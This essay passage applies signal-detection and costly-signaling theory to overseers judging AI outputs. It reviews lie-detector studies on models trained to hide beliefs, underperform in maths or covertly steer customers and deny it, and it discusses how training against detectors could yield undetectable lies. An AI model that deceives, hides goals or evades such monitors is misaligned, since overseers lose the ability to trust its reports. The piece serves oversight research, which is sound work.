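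Chisausky and colleagues reject the conclusion that the handicap hypothesis is invalid. They treat signals that burden the signaller heavily and signals that barely do as versions of one mechanism, because in both a deceiver loses more than it gains. The burden can even be the same for every signaller if the benefits differ. A hungry nestling gains more from a meal than a full one, so begging more can be worthwhile for it even if begging exposes both to the same danger.

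The illustrative balance shows how costly-signaling theory and Wiley's model can fit together. Costly-signaling theory explains why an unsuitable male doesn't exaggerate. At a threshold of 2.6, he does best not to if each unit of d′ would lose him about 0.24 of a mating or more. The prospect of that loss keeps him honest, so he never incurs it. Wiley's model explains how much a suitable male gives up to signal. He loses about 0.42 of a mating in total because his signal has to stand out from noise and exceed the female's threshold.

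Hackett, Schaefer and Ruxton also move toward combining these explanations in *Linking signal fidelity and the efficiency costs of communication*. They argue that honesty depends on more than the costs that deter cheating, because selection can also strongly favor accurate detection. Accurate detection depends on how much the signaler invests in producing a signal and how much the receiver invests in perceiving it.

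Some signals may be honest without waste or punishment. Hurd describes indices, which are honest because of a physical constraint. For example, the physics of sound makes a large toad croak more deeply than a small one. But the distinction between indices and handicaps is uncertain. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that a male red deer could grow a longer neck to deepen his roar without becoming a better fighter, but that the harm to his body would probably outweigh the benefit.

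Costly-signaling theory does not require perfect honesty either. In a model by Grafen and Rufus Johnstone, honest and deceptive signalers stably coexist because they use the same signal and receivers respond to its average value. Hurd compares this to a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, so everyone accepts the bills but treats each as worth $19. He suggests calling such signals ambiguous rather than deceptive, since a receiver adapted to the odds is gambling. A female that accepts 2.5% of unsuitable males at her best threshold gambles in the same way.

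## Judging whether an AI system's output is deceptive

Anyone who relies on an AI system has to decide whether to act on its outputs, some of which may be deceptive. In his chapter in Brumm's volume, Wiley says that many basic features of communication also apply to communication between humans and machines. He expects neither engineering nor evolution to produce error-free communication. His examples are nearly all of animals, so applying the model to AI deception goes beyond his claims.

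Here, the AI system is the signaler, and the receiver is an overseer, the person or program that checks the outputs. Honest outputs are the signal of interest, and deceptive outputs that resemble them are noise. The overseer responds by treating an output as honest and acting on it. Otherwise, the overseer rejects the output and sends it for review.

Researchers who build deception detectors use labels opposite to Wiley's. They count a deceptive output as the positive case, so they call an undetected lie a miss. In Wiley's terms the same event is a false alarm, like a bird fleeing from a false hawk call.

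| What the overseer does | Wiley's term | Detector researchers' term |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on an honest output | Correct detection | True negative |
| Rejects an honest output | Missed detection | False positive |
| Acts on a deceptive output | False alarm | False negative |
| Rejects a deceptive output | Correct rejection | True positive |

The threshold reverses as well. An overseer with a low threshold for trusting outputs has a high threshold for flagging them.

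### How the stakes change the best threshold

Suppose 99% of outputs are honest and d′ = 2. Acting on an honest output causes no loss. Reviewing a rejected output causes a loss of 1 and always reveals any deception. The table shows the thresholds the formula gives for four illustrative losses from acting on a deceptive output.

| Cost of acting on a deceptive output | β | Best threshold | Deceptive outputs accepted | Honest outputs rejected | Average loss per output |
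|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 58% | 1.4% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 2.16 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 3.31 | 0.05% | 90% | 0.95 |

At the lowest stakes, the best overseer accepts more than half of all deceptive outputs, even though accepting a deceptive output is nine times as bad as rejecting an honest one. It does so only because deception is rare. The bird is gullible for a different reason, which is that rejecting an honest signal is the worse error for it. Once the stakes are high enough to outweigh the rarity of deception, the overseer becomes as fastidious as a female choosing a mate.

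At the highest stakes, the overseer reviews nearly every output. Its average loss is 0.95, only about 5% below the loss of 1 from ignoring the detector and reviewing everything. No other threshold can do better, so only better detectability can reduce the loss further. If d′ rose to 4, the best overseer would reject about 20% of honest outputs, and its average loss would fall to 0.29. At the lowest stakes, the same improvement would save only about 0.05 per output, roughly a twelfth as much.

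### How well detectors separate lies from honest answers

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Two of the detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The "Apollo" probe uses the numbers computed while the model gives its answer, and the "Did-You-Lie" probe uses those computed while it replies to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector looks for a pattern in the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is another language model that reads the first model's written reasoning.

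The researchers prompted 31 models to lie about trivia. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The table compares results on the trained models with results on prompted lies by the models they were built from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer.

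| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can be converted into a rough d′. If the detector's scores for honest and deceptive outputs follow normal curves of equal width, the prompted lies correspond to a d′ of about 1.6 to 2.1, close to the value in the worked example, and the trained lies to about 0.4 to 1.0. With d′ = 1, the best overseer would accept 97% of deceptive outputs at the lowest stakes and review nearly all outputs at the highest, and in both cases it would do almost as well without a detector.

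Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of answers to everyday instructions. With d′ = 1, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches only about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A threshold halfway between the means of the honest and deceptive score distributions would give 0.69. A detector that partly distinguishes lies from honest answers can therefore score near 0.5 if its threshold is very strict.

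The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning showed signs of the hidden belief, a choice that favors a detector that reads the reasoning.

A mistake in setting the threshold can also distort a published result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens (the word fragments a model processes) instead of each answer's average score. When they corrected this, the same probe caught only 73.2% of lies.

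Newer probes are much better at detecting some lies that models were trained to tell. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 163,000 transcripts and trained probes that read many tokens and several layers of a model together. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the AI Security Institute's study. AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately underperformed in mathematics.

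Two details make the probes' advantage less clear. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials it had not flagged, which probably removed some hard cases. A much simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

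The best result came from a model trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials and flagged 2% of honest ones. At the same rates, a detector checking 10,000 ordinary outputs, 100 of them deceptive, would flag 94 deceptive outputs and 198 honest ones, so about two in three flags would be mistaken. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

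Whether those rates are good enough depends on how much is lost by acting on a deceptive output. If the loss is 10, the detector reduces the average loss to about 0.035, compared with 0.10 from accepting everything. If the loss is 10,000, the six deceptive outputs that get through raise the average loss to about 6, six times the loss from reviewing everything. The overseer could set a stricter standard for trusting outputs, but if the humps are normal distributions, the same detector would then reject about 30% of honest ones.

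Lies also seem easier to detect in larger or more capable models, at least when researchers elicit the lies. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was 70–80% on models with more than 7 billion parameters and above 90% on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across their 31 models, but only for prompted lies.

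### Why it is hard to know which outputs are deceptive

Wheeler could look for a predator when a capuchin gave an alarm call. With an AI system, knowing that a statement is false may not be enough to tell whether it is deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model that says something false may be following a trained reflex or playing a role set by the prompt. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case the false statement is sincere.

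Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, but the most serious risks involve systems that resemble the poker player.

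An overseer suffers the same harm from a reflexive lie as from a planned one with the same content, so setting a threshold in Wiley's model doesn't require distinguishing them. But the distinction matters for estimating d′, because the two kinds of lie may have little in common inside the AI system, and a probe that detects reflexive lies well might miss planned ones.

Cooney and colleagues therefore separate two hopes for lie detectors. They consider it plausible that a detector could help auditors find bad behavior, even if it responds only to something correlated with lying. But they think current methods are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it lacks a certain goal.

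They also point out that the tests are circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can expose, so the results may overstate how easily the lies that matter most can be detected.

Even the available labels can be wrong. Liars' Bench, a 2025 test collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes questions that models may answer incorrectly to avoid helping someone cause harm. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check these labels, its labels differed from 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. The checking model also makes mistakes, but if all the disputed "lying" labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies. This possibility makes it harder to interpret their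 report that earlier detectors performed near chance in many Liars' Bench settings.

A poor probe result can be ambiguous. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have worked correctly on the model that underperformed in mathematics, because the model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal when asked. When they included an example of the hidden behavior in the conversation, AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. The model that promoted the cloud company behaved normally when told that the user was on a free plan, and the probe then flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-plan role, might in a sense have "believed" those denials.

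Testing a detector takes more labeled examples when the stakes are high. In the worked example, the overseer with 10,000 at stake accepts about 0.05% of deceptive outputs. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, researchers would need to test the detector on about 6,000 independent, confirmed deceptions like those the overseer would face, and it would have to catch every one.

### Unknown frequencies and losses that do not average out

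Natural selection can adjust a bird's threshold to the frequency of false calls without the bird knowing that frequency, but an overseer has to estimate how often the AI system deceives. If accepting a deceptive output is 10,000 times as bad as rejecting an honest one, and d′ = 2, the overseer should reject 56% of honest outputs when 0.1% of outputs are deceptive, and more than 99% when 10% are.

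When deception is rare, counting flags is not enough to establish whether any outputs are deceptive. A detector that catches 94% of deceptive outputs and flags 2% of honest ones would flag 2.9% of all outputs if 1% were deceptive. If its false-positive rate were actually 2.9%, it would flag the same share even if every output were honest.

Copies of one model create a further difficulty. Suppose that ten copies tell the same lie and the detector misses 6% of lies. If its errors were independent, it would almost certainly catch at least one copy, but if it responded identically to every copy, it would have a 6% chance of missing all ten. The average number of missed lies is 0.6 in both cases, so adding up the expected harm from each lie does not show the difference. Results in *Telling FIBS* suggest that errors do cluster, since the same kind of probe did very well on some models and poorly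 on others.

Expected utility is also a less natural guide when one error could cause permanent damage. A threshold that occasionally gets a bird killed can still spread, because other birds with the same genes survive. An overseer may have no similar population across which losses average out. In the example with 10,000 at stake, the best threshold lets through about 5 deceptive outputs per million. If any one of them could be catastrophic, an average loss of 0.95 is a poor guide to what will happen. Raising the amount at stake to 1 million makes the overseer reject more than 99.9% of honest outputs, so the detector is no longer practical.

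### When the signaler adapts to the detector

The calculations so far treat the AI system's behavior as fixed. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a sender that adapts. The sender knows which of two statements is true and reports one of them. A detector raises an alarm more often for lies than for truthful reports, and the receiver then guesses which statement is true. The sender always prefers a wrong guess, and lying itself carries no penalty.

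This game has no equilibrium in which the sender is always honest, because the sender would gain by lying to a receiver that trusted every report. If one fact is much more common than the other, the receiver guesses that fact and ignores both the report and the alarm. If the facts are about equally common, the sender sometimes lies, with a probability that depends on the detector's two error rates.

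A detector that flags 90% of lies and 30% of truthful reports has the same 60-percentage-point gap as one that flags 70% and 10%. If the two possible facts are equally likely and equally important to guess correctly, the equations of Pawlick and colleagues imply that the sender tells the truth 75% of the time with the first detector and 25% with the second.

With the first detector, the sender lies just often enough that an alarm leaves the receiver undecided. Lies are three times as likely as truthful reports to cause an alarm, so truthful reports must be three times as common as lies. With the second detector, the receiver is undecided when there is no alarm. Truthful reports are three times as likely as lies to cause no alarm, so lies must be three times as common. The receiver guesses correctly 75% of the time in both cases, so the sender's greater honesty with the first detector does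 not make the receiver better off.

The game models only part of the problem of judging AI output. Its sender always wants to mislead the receiver, whereas an AI system that is honest 99% of the time may seldom have a reason to mislead anyone. The game also fixes the detector's error rates, so the sender can change how often it lies but not how detectable its lies are.

Training could change d′ itself. If a developer rewards a model for outputs that a detector passes, the model may become more honest, or it may produce deceptive outputs that the detector scores as honest. In Wiley's signal-detection balance, suitable males benefit from standing out, which raises d′. The developer's reward could lower d′, and the overseer might see only that the detector flagged fewer outputs.

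Cooney and colleagues did not train models against their detectors, but they call doing so an important next step. Training for concealment alone may already have weakened their Did-You-Lie probe. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a model was prompted to hide its belief about the user's gender, but lower on models trained to hide it.
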